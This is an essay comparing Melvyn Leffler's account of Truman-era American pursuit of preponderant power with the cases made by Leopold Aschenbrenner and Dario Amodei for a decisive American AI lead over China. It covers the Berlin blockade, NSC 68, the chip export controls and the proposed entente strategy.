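# Leffler's "A Preponderance of Power" and the Quest for a Decisive AI Lead

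## What Leffler argued about American strategy after 1945

*A Preponderance of Power* is Melvyn Leffler's history of American foreign policy under President Harry Truman (1945–1953). Leffler, an American historian, argues that Truman's officials sought overwhelming superiority over the Soviet Union, mainly because they feared what a rival might gain in a broken postwar world. Some writers on artificial intelligence now recommend a similar course towards China. The best known are Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who want the United States and its allies to develop the most powerful AI systems well before China does. There is no evidence that either drew on Leffler, so this comparison is only between their arguments.

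A state has a preponderance of power when it and its allies have enough military, economic and political superiority to shape the international order, not merely balance a rival. Such superiority can frighten the other side into arming. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe, and the rival responds in kind. The nearest equivalent in the AI debate is a decisive lead, an advantage in AI large enough to let its holder prevail over a rival or set the terms of a settlement. People who argue for such a lead usually have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Much of their argument depends on compute, meaning the advanced chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI models.

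### The thesis

*A Preponderance of Power* (Leffler 1992) draws on military and intelligence records that the US government began to declassify in bulk in the 1970s, including papers of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Department of Defense. Other historians had used these files for specialised studies, but Leffler used them to write a single account of national security policy across the whole Truman presidency. The book won the Bancroft Prize, a leading American award for history, in 1993.

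Leffler's account has to explain why officials in Washington felt insecure in 1945, when the United States was much stronger than the Soviet Union. In *Cold War and Global Hegemony, 1945-1991*, a later essay for the College Board, Leffler wrote that American output was three times that of the Soviet Union and five times that of Britain, and that the country held two-thirds of the world's gold reserves and three-quarters of its invested capital. The war had killed around 27 million Soviet inhabitants and about 400,000 Americans. The Soviet Union also had "no strategic air force, no real navy, and no atomic bomb", according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Safeguarding Democratic Capitalism*, a review of Leffler's collected essays.

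In *The American Conception of National Security* (2019), a chapter that first appeared as an article in 1984, Leffler shows that American officers and civilian leaders did not expect the Red Army to march west. They thought Stalin understood Soviet military weakness and wanted to avoid another war. They were alarmed by conditions outside the Soviet Union, which Moscow had not caused but stood to benefit from. The defeat of Germany and Japan had left vacuums of power, colonial empires were breaking up, and many Europeans blamed capitalism for both the Depression and the war. Communist parties were growing rapidly. According to Leffler's College Board essay, membership rose from 5,000 in 1943 to 1.7 million at the end of 1945 in Italy, and from 28,000 to 750,000 between May and September 1945 in Czechoslovakia. In one of its first reports, the CIA named economic collapse in Western Europe,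 with communists coming to power as a result, as the greatest danger to American security.

Leffler next connects Europe's troubles to life in the United States. If communists took power in Western Europe and East Asia, Moscow might gain the use of Eurasia's industry, raw materials and labour without fighting for them. American officials had just seen in the Second World War what a hostile state could do with resources on that scale. In *The New Cold War Debate*, a review essay on several Cold War histories, Rose quotes Leffler's description of the expected result at home: Washington would have to restructure the economy, "regiment its foreign trade, and monitor its domestic foes". Truman made a similar argument in public in March 1947, warning that the unchecked spread of state control abroad would force the United States to curtail freedom at home.

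Leffler defines "national security" broadly. Edel, in *Book Review Roundtable*, summarises it as the defence of core values from external threats. Jacqueline Hazelton of the Naval War College, writing in the same roundtable, quotes Leffler's list of those values, which includes an economy of open markets, free enterprise and private property; the rule of law and personal freedom; and the safety of the country's people, territory and sovereignty. Hazelton finds the concept "squishy". Under this definition, a communist government in Rome threatened the United States through a series of further events that might or might not follow, whereas a narrower definition would have treated it as a misfortune for Italy. The broad definition sets no obvious limit to what counts as a threat, and Hazelton notes that Leffler recognises how it can encourage officials to inflate threats.

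Officials wanted superiority, even though a balance might have been cheaper and less provocative, because Soviet troops, which a balance of armies could have kept at home, were not their main worry. To remove the conditions they feared, they had to rebuild two defeated enemies, tie both to the West and protect them while they were weak. They needed a wide margin of strength to do this without Moscow daring to intervene. In a passage that Rose quotes, Leffler describes the policy as a product of "fear and power", because officials feared where world conditions might lead in the long run and knew that in the short run the United States had the means to prevent it, if it could find the will.

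The strategy also required the United States to keep its lead over its allies. Layne's *From Preponderance to Offshore Balancing* (1997), a critique of American grand strategy that borrows its key term from Leffler, quotes his finding that "neither an integrated Europe nor a united Germany nor an independent Japan" could be allowed to become a third force or a neutral bloc. Washington wanted its allies strong enough to help contain the Soviet Union but, on Layne's reading, too weak to challenge American leadership.

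It is harder to say when superiority became a deliberate aim. According to The Strategy Bridge, defence officials took for granted from the start that the United States would have control of the Atlantic and Pacific, an undisturbed sphere of influence in Latin America and a general preponderance of power. But in 1945 the government also hoped to work with Moscow on terms compatible with vital American interests, and did not yet see the relationship as zero-sum. Leffler titles his chapter on that year "Ambivalence, Disorganization, and the East European Litmus Test". The word "preponderance" appears in a chapter title only for September 1951 to January 1953. Officials seem to have assumed American superiority at first, and made it a goal as they came to doubt that it would last.

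### Recovery in Europe and Japan

The United States turned to economic aid before military aid. By 1947 officials had concluded that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which they had designed during the war, were too new and too poorly funded to revive European trade. That June, Secretary of State George Marshall announced what became the Marshall Plan. The United States would supply dollars so that European governments could buy food and fuel, keep people employed, weaken the appeal of communist parties and stay out of a Soviet economic orbit. Success was still uncertain in 1948, when *Review of Current Trends*, a State Department planning paper, only assumed that Western Europe would be saved from communist control.

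The plan needed German coal and factories, so economic recovery became part of the security dilemma. Washington offered aid to the Soviet Union and its allies, but Stalin would not accept a rebuilt Germany inside a western bloc or let Eastern Europe join an economic federation open to western capital and information. In Leffler's account, Stalin saw both as threats to Soviet security because he expected German power to revive and wanted a say in controlling it. From late 1947 he tightened his grip on Eastern Europe, encouraged the communist coup in Czechoslovakia and began a new round of purges, which confirmed western fears.

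The French were frightened too. They feared that a revived Germany might act on its own again and that reviving it might provoke a Soviet attack. They asked for military aid and guarantees, and the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, which founded NATO, was largely a response to those requests. American troops in Europe served to contain the new West German state as well as the Soviet Union, which historians call double containment. The Europeans also helped shape the American commitment by demanding protection in return for accepting Washington's plans for Germany.

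The same logic shaped American policy in Japan, where the occupation authorities began to shift from political reform to economic recovery in 1948. Japan's earlier growth had depended on Manchuria, China and Korea, which were coming under communist control, so officials looked to Southeast Asia for raw materials and markets. Nationalist movements there, some led by communists, were fighting to end colonial rule. When France set up a client government in Vietnam in 1949 to oppose the communist leader Ho Chi Minh, the United States backed France in its colonial war, partly to keep an ally and partly to keep the region open to Japan. Truman also gave security guarantees to the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand to reassure them, because they feared Japan's return.

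### The German currency reform and the Berlin blockade

The clearest example of how officials weighed risk comes from 1948. The four victors had each occupied a zone of Germany and a sector of Berlin, which lay about a hundred miles inside the Soviet zone. The old currency had lost most of its value, so firms held back goods and people bartered, which left little for Marshall aid to build on. The four powers could not agree on a common replacement, so on 20 June 1948 the United States, Britain and France introduced the Deutsche Mark in the three western zones.

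Three days later the Soviet authorities announced their own new currency for the eastern zone and all of Berlin. The western powers responded by introducing the Deutsche Mark in their sectors of the city. On 24 June Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals leading to those sectors, where more than two million people lived.

American officials had reason to expect trouble. Soviet forces had been restricting western military traffic to Berlin since April, and the French had said that they feared a Soviet attack. Layne and Schwarz (1993), in *American Hegemony–Without an Enemy*, write that American statesmen knew their aims would make the Soviet Union less secure and so raise the risk of war. In his College Board essay, Leffler writes, more mildly, that officials "hoped" Stalin would not interfere with the plans for western Germany. Both can be true if officials saw the danger and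 went ahead in hope. There is good evidence that they foresaw some reaction, but much weaker evidence that they foresaw a full blockade.

The atomic monopoly made the risk look acceptable. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to August 1949. James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, explained the reasoning in a letter to Senator Chan Gurney in December 1947. He wrote that the United States could take otherwise unacceptable risks as long as it could outproduce the world, control the sea and strike inland with the atomic bomb. He saw the years before a rival could mount a comparable attack as years of opportunity.

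Truman's conduct in the crisis fits this reasoning. He used British and American aircraft to supply the western sectors instead of giving up the city or sending an armed convoy to force the road, which left Stalin to decide whether to shoot first. In July Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. This type had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, although the aircraft he sent had not been modified to carry atomic weapons. The National Security Council's *Staff Study* (1952) records that the council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy, received a report on American policy for atomic warfare on 10 September, in the third month of the blockade. Stalin did not attack the airlift, and he lifted the blockade in May 1949. That month the western zones became the Federal Republic of Germany, which he had tried to prevent.

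It is hard to judge how much of this the bomb achieved. The United States had about 50 atomic weapons at the end of 1948 and six times as many two years later. Even in 1950, *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's review of American strategy, expressed doubt that an atomic strike which destroyed every planned target would make Moscow sue for terms or keep Soviet forces from occupying Western Europe. In 1948, then, the monopoly could hardly have saved Europe in a war. It could only deter one, and by Leffler's account Stalin did not want war anyway. The bomb had also failed to win concessions in Eastern Europe. Rose notes that disputes there had shown American officials by the end of 1945 that having the bomb would not get them their way everywhere. It was more useful for protecting the buildup of the western zones than for changing Soviet policy in the east.

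### The Soviet bomb, NSC 68 and rearmament

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Officials who had relied on the American monopoly chose to seek a new margin of superiority rather than accept a balance and trim their commitments. On 31 January 1950 Truman wrote to Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, in support of work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The chapter *NSC-68* in *America's Cold Warrior*, a book about the official Paul Nitze, recounts that the letter also called for a review of American objectives in peace and war in light of the Soviet bomb. Nitze ran the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, which took on the review, and he became the main author of the resulting document, NSC 68. The Soviet test was not the only prompt. In *Fourth oral history interview with Paul Nitze* (McKinzie, 1975), Nitze traced the document's origins to the period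 after the Chinese communists had consolidated their position.

NSC 68 called military power an "indispensable backdrop" to containment, which it described as "a policy of calculated and gradual coercion". In Leffler's reading, which emphasizes the coercion, officials wanted a larger arsenal partly to deter an attack in Europe and partly to regain the freedom of action that the atomic monopoly had given them, so that the United States could intervene in Asia and elsewhere without fear of Soviet countermoves. Another passage, which Layne and Schwarz quote, suggests that fear of Moscow was not the only motive. It says the United States "would probably pursue" the effort to build a healthy international community "even if there were no Soviet threat". Historians still disagree about how much importance to give that sentence.

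Truman held back at first because of the cost. Then North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and rearmament followed quickly. Federal budget tables put national defence outlays at about $13.7 billion in the fiscal year 1950 and $52.8 billion in 1953, nearly four times as much. The stockpile grew faster still, according to the year-end totals that the US government has since declassified:

| | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 | 1950 | 1951 | 1952 | 1953 |
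|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear warheads | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 | 299 | 438 | 841 | 1,169 |

More than nine-tenths of the growth over these years came after 1948, most of it after the monopoly had ended. Outside estimates give the Soviet Union about 5 warheads in 1950 and 120 in 1953, so the American lead remained very large. The lead provided less safety than one might expect from its size, because even a small Soviet arsenal could threaten allied cities and, in time, American ones. The lead in hydrogen weapons was brief. The United States tested its first thermonuclear device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a smaller one, of a different design, in August 1953.

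### Where the phrase comes from

American strategy papers used the word "preponderant" before it described an American goal. In NSC 68, the National Security Council used it for a degree of strength that no single nation had been able to attain for several centuries. A policy statement in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1951, Asia and the Pacific* used it for the Soviet position in Asia, which the United States meant to eliminate. Layne and Schwarz credit Nitze with the phrase "preponderant power" as an American aim. The line usually quoted, to the effect that preponderant power must be the object of US policy, comes from the Policy Planning Staff's work in 1952, when the government was reviewing NSC 68. The papers from that review in the State Department's *United States National Security Policy* include a memorandum from Nitze to the deputy under secretary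 of state and a policy statement he drafted.

Charles Bohlen, the State Department's counselor and one of its leading Soviet specialists, added a note of caution in *The Bases of Soviet Action*, a paper he wrote for the review on what might lead Moscow to act. He did not question the need for strength. He thought the Soviet Union would probably attack if it could land a "decisive" first blow, one that left the United States incapable of further serious action, at little risk to the Soviet regime. The West therefore could not let the military balance tip that far. But Bohlen thought Soviet leaders might also attack if they became convinced that the West was about to. The facts that could convince them would probably have to include "a physical preponderance of Western strength" together with a menacing political attitude. On this view, Moscow could tolerate Western superiority as long as Washington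 did not appear ready to use it, which limited the "gradual coercion" proposed in NSC 68. Bohlen added that war could also come from miscalculation or accident between two armed and arming powers.

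## Leffler's verdict and the historians who dispute it

Leffler judges the Truman administration favourably overall, but he sorts its policies into wise, prudent and foolish ones. He explained the distinction in *New Perspectives on the Cold War*, a 1998 interview with William Ferris, then chairman of the US National Endowment for the Humanities.

### Wise, prudent and foolish

Leffler thinks officials' wisest decision was to put the economic recovery of Western Europe and Japan first in 1947 and 1948, and to promote liberal democratic governments there. He credits them with seeing that communism was most likely to gain from economic distress. He also thinks they were shrewd to work out the details of Marshall aid with each European government instead of imposing them.

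Leffler uses "prudent", which is cooler praise, for the rebuilding of western Germany and its ties to the West, which raised tensions with Moscow. He thinks the risk was sensible given the weakness of the countries around the Soviet Union and the character of Stalin's regime. Chester Pach, a historian of American foreign policy, takes prudence to be the book's main judgement. In the roundtable that opens with Ahlberg (2018), *Introduction to the Roundtable on Melvyn Leffler, Safeguarding Democratic Capitalism*, Pach writes that Leffler found policymakers "not so much foolish or wise as prudent".

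Leffler's first criticism is that officials exaggerated the Soviet military threat. American war plans assumed that Soviet forces would quickly overrun Europe, much of the Middle East and large parts of northeast Asia. Planners paid much less attention to how likely a war was, and when they did consider it, they saw little chance of one.

He also thinks Washington attached too much importance to the Third World. The mistaken belief that Japan's recovery depended on Southeast Asia helped draw the United States into Indochina. According to the College Board essay, the Korean War set off Japan's recovery, and exports to North America then sustained it. Stalin, meanwhile, gave Ho Chi Minh's communists almost no support.

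Leffler's last complaint is that officials came to rely more on arms than on economic reconstruction. The shift began before the Korean War, which greatly accelerated it. In a later essay, which Pach discusses, Leffler argued that tight budgets produce creative strategy more often than abundance does. The Truman years fit that claim fairly well. The decisions Leffler admires most date from when Truman held defence spending down, and much of what Leffler criticises came after those limits ended.

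### How far each side was responsible

Leffler told Ferris that the rivalry was inevitable but that its "magnitude and scope were controllable". He traces the inevitable part to Germany. Truman's advisers feared a revived Germany might join forces with the Soviet Union, while Soviet leaders feared it might threaten them, either alone or as a western ally. Leffler does not think the contest in the Third World or the size of the arms race was inevitable.

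The Marshall Plan is Leffler's main example of a good policy that made relations with the Soviet Union worse. Soviet officials at first considered taking part, but concluded that they would have to release economic information that exposed their country's weakness, and that Polish coal and other Eastern European resources would go to western industry. American officials did not really want Moscow to accept, since Congress might then have refused the money. They also hoped to loosen the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe, so the danger that Soviet leaders saw to their sphere of influence was real.

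Leffler (1996) writes in *Inside Enemy Archives*, an essay on books that used newly opened communist records, that "probably nothing" the United States could have done would have removed Soviet suspicions in the early years of the Cold War. He adds that American words and actions still increased Soviet anxiety and contributed to the arms race.

Some of Leffler's best evidence comes from after Truman's presidency. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union from the mid-1950s, disliked the American habit of bargaining from strength and decided he needed strength of his own. Leffler cites a study by Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who found that the American buildup of the early 1960s, and American claims of nuclear superiority, made Soviet leaders feel increasingly threatened. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 both to protect Fidel Castro's government and to change the balance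 of power. The very large American superiority at the time helped cause the crisis.

When people ask Leffler whether the United States caused the Cold War, he says it played a role. But he thinks this is the wrong question, because outcomes worse than a cold war were possible. He prefers to ask whether American policies were intelligent, which means weighing the alarm they caused the Soviets against what they gained.

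### Soviet choices and the new archives

Sarah Paine, a historian at the Naval War College, thinks Leffler looks at only one side of the contest. In the roundtable that Edel introduced, she calls this "half-court tennis". One of her examples is the Truman Doctrine, the president's promise in March 1947 to support countries resisting communism. Leffler had written that the full Soviet clampdown on Eastern Europe came after it. Paine accepts the order of events but denies that the doctrine caused the clampdown. The clampdown began in 1944, when the Red Army overthrew the governments of Romania and Bulgaria. By November 1945 Moscow controlled the ministries of the interior and justice in both countries, and by 1947 the clampdown was well under way. It took time to complete because the region was so large.

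Paine thinks the larger dispute depends on what Stalin wanted. If he wanted only a buffer zone, the United States could have compromised with him, but if he meant to impose communism on the rest of the world, concessions would have helped him do it. She adds that the United States may have had an unlimited aim of its own, to eliminate communism, which would explain why Moscow was reluctant to compromise.

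Leffler concentrated on Washington because he thought Soviet aims and motives "remain unknowable", an explanation quoted in *Thank Gaddis*, a 1997 review hostile to his school of history. That was a fair position in 1992, but it became harder to hold as Moscow opened some of its files.

John Lewis Gaddis, probably the best-known American historian of the Cold War, used those files in *We Now Know* (1997) to argue that Stalin was chiefly to blame. Rose records that Gaddis had once called Leffler's work "the best book anyone has yet written" on the American part in the conflict's origins. According to American Diplomacy's *Review of We Now Know* (1999), Gaddis holds that some rivalry was certain, but that it took the form it did because Stalin equated security with territory and saw conciliation as weakness. In American Diplomacy's *The New Cold War History* (1998), Gaddis adds that Stalin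 believed until his death that capitalist states were too greedy to unite against him, which left him unprepared for the Marshall Plan and NATO.

Leffler responded in 1999 with an essay in the *American Historical Review*, "The Cold War: What Do 'We Now Know'?". He objected that Gaddis had declared the Cold War unavoidable under Stalin without looking closely at what Stalin did. Leffler had already gone through much of the evidence in 1996 and concluded that Stalin improvised, while Gaddis saw his conduct as the product of a fixed character. Norman Naimark, who studied the Soviet occupation of Germany, found no master plan for the country. Stalin told a Polish politician that communism suited Poland as a saddle suits a cow. Hungarian communists asked the Soviet foreign minister in 1947 what Moscow intended for Hungary and got no clear answer. Soviet war plans for 1946 and 1947 assumed a western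 attack, followed by a Soviet retreat and then a counter-offensive. Leffler accepts that Marxist-Leninist ideas coloured how Soviet leaders saw the West and made them feel more threatened, but he thinks they mostly used those ideas to justify decisions made for reasons of state.

This evidence counts against a plan for world conquest, but not against Paine's point about timing. Naimark concluded that Soviet officers "bolshevized the zone" in eastern Germany because they knew no other way to organise a society. For the people living there and for officials watching from Washington, the result was much the same as if there had been a plan. The records are also incomplete. Leffler said in 1998 that historians still lacked the most important documents on Stalin's policies and might never get them.

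The two men agree more about the early years than their dispute suggests, since Leffler also thinks the United States could not have won Stalin's trust. They disagree more about the later years. If Soviet hostility was fixed, extra American strength did little to provoke it. Leffler thinks it varied with American conduct, at least in degree, so the later buildup made it worse.

### Capitalism and domestic politics

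Bruce Cumings, a historian of the Korean War, attacked the book from the left. He belongs to the revisionists, who trace American policy to the needs of the American economy, and complained that "the word capitalism barely intrudes" on Leffler's text. In his own account, the United States dominated a world capitalist system and built up client states to serve it. The *New Republic* magazine attacked the book from the other direction, calling it "the sacred text of neo-revisionism" and faulting it for giving too little weight to communist ideology and Truman's moral concerns.

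Leffler's reply to the roundtable that Ahlberg introduced contains a good answer to Cumings, although he was responding to another historian, Campbell Craig. He agrees with the revisionists that officials wanted above all to preserve democratic capitalism at home. The revisionists believed that officials sought foreign markets to prevent depression and unrest, because American factories produced more than Americans could buy. Leffler came to think that the greater danger lay abroad, in aggressive states and closed economies. The two explanations are hard to separate because both would lead officials to rebuild Germany and keep world markets open. The sentence in NSC 68 about pursuing the same goals without a Soviet threat gives the revisionists some support.

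Leffler blames American errors on poor judgement, which implies that wiser officials could have avoided them. Craig argues that if such errors keep recurring, something in American politics must encourage them, and he suspects that politicians gain by exaggerating threats. Jeffrey Meiser, a political scientist in the roundtable that Edel introduced, suggests that Truman needed dramatic language to win over Congress and the public, and that this language may then have alarmed his own officials.

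Leffler does not accept that public opinion decided policy. He told Ferris that talking tough to Moscow was popular but paying for containment was not, so electoral advantage cannot explain the whole programme. But he also said the campaign for the Marshall Plan tended to magnify the Soviet menace, and that Congress passed the money only after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia. Both points support Craig and Meiser. Leffler came closer to their view in his later work on the attacks of 11 September 2001, where he wrote that governments appeal to national values to win support for building up power, and that this power then tempts them to overreach.

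### Why Leffler rejects the comparison with China

In a 2019 essay for *The Atlantic*, Leffler calls the Cold War analogy "profoundly wrong" because three conditions that produced that conflict are missing. The essay is also available from Defense One as *America's Rivalry With China Is Nothing Like the Cold War* (2019).

First, the Cold War followed thirty years of world war and depression, which had discredited capitalism in much of the world, whereas the present rivalry follows thirty years of peace among the great powers, growing trade and falling poverty.

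Power is also distributed differently now. In the 1940s, Stalin had weak or occupied countries on his borders, and American officials expected the public to demand that US troops come home. China's neighbours include Japan, India, Russia and South Korea, and the United States has long-standing bases and alliances in Asia. Leffler doubts that anyone can seriously believe China is about to take over the resources of Europe and Asia, which is what Americans most feared the Soviet Union would do.

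Finally, he thinks China has little ideological appeal. After the war, communist parties won 20 to 40 per cent of the vote in free elections in France and Italy, and Soviet planning attracted nationalists across Asia and Africa. He writes that China, by contrast, has "no universalist ideology to sell". Jo and Weiss (2026), in *The Ideology Trap*, support this point with a more careful scheme. They ask whether a state's ideology claims to apply to everyone or only to its own nation, and how widely the state promotes it. They conclude that China differs from the Soviet Union in important ways, and that Soviet ideology changed so much that there was no single Cold War to use as a comparison.

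Some differences between China and the Soviet Union make China the harder rival. The National Interest's *China Is Not the Soviet Union* (2021) recalls that George Kennan, the diplomat who first set out the case for containment, judged in 1946 that the Soviet Union was much the weaker side and likely to withdraw when it met strong resistance. That is harder to say of China, whose leaders appear to think the balance is moving in their favour. Leffler says little about this possibility in his essay. He compares China to the United States between the 1890s and the 1920s, a rising power that pushed Britain out of its neighbourhood and expected deference.

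Other scholars doubt the analogy but still draw on the period. Walt (2019), in *Yesterday's Cold War Shows How to Beat China Today*, looks for the advantages that helped the United States win, and McFaul (2022) for successes to repeat as well as mistakes to avoid.

Leffler thinks rebuilding western Germany was worth the risk because European recovery was valuable whatever Moscow did, and because officials believed that American military strength, including the atomic bomb, would deter a Soviet attack. The United States also had almost no trade with the Soviet Union to lose. Because it has a great deal to lose with China, he argues that the possible gains from confrontation no longer justify the risks. He would strengthen American alliances in Asia and act against the theft of intellectual property, while working with Beijing on trade, climate change, pandemics and weapons proliferation.

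Anyone who uses *A Preponderance of Power* to argue for superiority over China is therefore relying on a historian who denies that China and the Soviet Union are alike. His objections do not settle whether the reasoning about superiority still applies, because they concern China's surroundings, its appeal and its place in world trade. Leffler's 2019 essay does not mention AI, and it discusses technology only where he criticises intellectual-property theft and China's practice of making western firms hand over technology in return for access to its market. He does not consider whether a rival with few openings on its borders could gain a comparable advantage from a technology it developed at home.

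## The case for a decisive American lead in AI

To gain an advantage from AI, China needs electricity, skilled researchers and advanced chips, but it does not need weak neighbours. It is short only of the chips, so American policy has concentrated on them. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, made a very large lead an aim of that policy in a speech in September 2022.

### Sullivan's speech and the chip controls

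For years American officials had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of rivals in certain key technologies, an approach that Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, called a "sliding scale". He abandoned it for technologies that many others depend on, such as advanced logic and memory chips. In these, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". A sliding scale lets a rival improve as long as the leader improves too, but Sullivan's aim sets no point at which the lead is large enough.

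Sullivan also saw export controls, the legal limits on selling such technology abroad, as a way to weaken an adversary. He said allied restrictions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and that controls could over time "degrade their battlefield capabilities". He did not predict superintelligence or describe a settlement with Beijing.

In a later article in *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan wrote that U.S. policy had for decades assumed that America's lead over China was durable, "perhaps even self-sustaining". Truman's officials had begun with a similar assumption.

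Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules in October 2023, after the American chip designer Nvidia began selling Chinese customers chips that fell just below the limits. President Donald Trump partly reversed this policy in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and pay the US government 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 was much more powerful than the chip Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier rules, but the US still barred sales of Nvidia's newest line. Selling China the previous generation while withholding the latest is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned.

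### Aschenbrenner's argument

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives much stronger reasons for wanting a lead. The series of essays begins with a forecast about AI research and ends with an offer to China.

Aschenbrenner thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the mental work of a human expert, could plausibly arrive by 2027. In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argues that such systems would soon take over AI research, because researchers do that work entirely on computers. A leading company had a few hundred researchers in 2024. He estimates that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers.

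By Aschenbrenner's estimate, better algorithms were making AI training roughly three times as efficient each year (half an order of magnitude), which compounds to a 100,000-fold gain over a decade (five orders of magnitude). If automated researchers worked ten times as fast as people had, they would make the decade's gain in one year. He compares the result to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI models released four years apart, but starting from systems already as capable as expert researchers.

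Aschenbrenner accepts that the most important bottleneck is the supply of chips for experiments, which would not grow with the number of researchers. He therefore claims only a tenfold speed-up from about a million times as much research effort. He thinks automated researchers could get ten times as much from the same chips by avoiding bugs, testing ideas at small scale and predicting results better. The objection he finds most compelling comes from his friend James Bradbury, who argues that tens of thousands of academics already do this kind of research yet contribute little to progress at the leading companies.

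Later events have supported at least the direction of the forecast. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own successors.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive military lead is the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce decades of military progress in a few years, so a lead of one to three years, or even months if progress were fast enough, could be just as decisive.

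He thinks this advantage would probably hold even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. Truman's officials could never claim as much for the atomic monopoly. But this part of the argument depends on inventions that do not yet exist, and the Gulf War is not evidence for it because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

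Aschenbrenner most fears that a dictatorship will gain a decisive lead in AI first. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police who might refuse orders or join a coup. Robotic forces could obey one leader perfectly while AI systems checked every citizen for disloyalty, so the regime might never fall. Aschenbrenner writes that he does "not know the intentions" of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), but that its record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs, makes the risk too great. Truman's officials similarly worried about what Moscow could do with Eurasia's resources, whatever Stalin intended at the time.

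Aschenbrenner did not expect chip controls to be enough. In 2024 China could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he thought it might produce them in large numbers within a few years. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. It could also steal American AI companies' algorithms and models because the companies guarded them so poorly.

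A lead would also give developers time to work on safety. Nobody knows how to reliably control AI systems much smarter than people, and developers might need to stop for six months at a critical moment to make sure they can. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States could "cash in" part of a two-year lead for such a pause, but would race on for fear of China if its lead were only two months.

Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty as a way out of the race, at least in the early phase. Arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could win by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country that cheated could win outright. The same logic makes the race dangerous for the leader, since a rival that expects to fall behind permanently has a strong reason to attack the leader's data centres while it still can. Aschenbrenner calls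 the early incentives for first strikes "tremendous".

### The government project and the offer to China

In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that Washington will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. The companies would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps into a joint venture that worked with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He doubts that start-ups can keep out Chinese spies or slow down together when safety requires it, and he does not want a CEO to command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world.

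Aschenbrenner would bring in Britain for its AI researchers, Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain, and other NATO members for their industry. He hopes these partners would act as a check on American power. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the bomb against others without each other's consent. The precedent is discouraging, because Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, once the bomb existed.

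The coalition would offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to attack them with it. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. China would get its offer once it was clear that the United States would "decisively win". The United States would promise to share the benefits and not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept limits on the spread of the technology.

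Aschenbrenner says that the United States did the same with nuclear weapons and that no other path has worked. He cites Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace in December 1953, four months after the Soviet hydrogen test, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the treaty together in the 1960s. An agreement between two armed rivals to keep the bomb from other countries is poor evidence that a rival will accept permanent inferiority.

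Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have done worse than his technical ones. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (May 2026), Dubach found the forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and observed that looser export controls conflicted with the security response Aschenbrenner had expected. *How did Leopold do* (2026), a check done largely by Anthropic's model Claude, named AI revenue as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had forecast $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the best figure in March 2026 was $60 billion.

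### Amodei's entente

Amodei proposed his own strategy in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. He called the strategy an entente, in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in AI and offers to share the benefits with others on certain conditions. Tegmark writes in his critique, *The AGI Entente Delusion*, that the RAND Corporation also uses the word "entente" and that others privately call the strategy "hegemony".

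The coalition of democracies would first secure its supply of chips, expand quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary in the *Journal of Political Risk*, quotes Amodei's description of the rest of the plan. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick, and offer a share in the benefits of AI, the carrot, to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain.

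Amodei's bargain would require more of Beijing than Aschenbrenner's. As the same commentary points out, Amodei also wants to use AI to defeat censorship in autocracies and so help democratise them. Chinese leaders who trusted the promise of non-interference could accept Aschenbrenner's terms and stay in power, but by accepting Amodei's they would help weaken their own rule. Stalin turned down Marshall aid for a similar reason.

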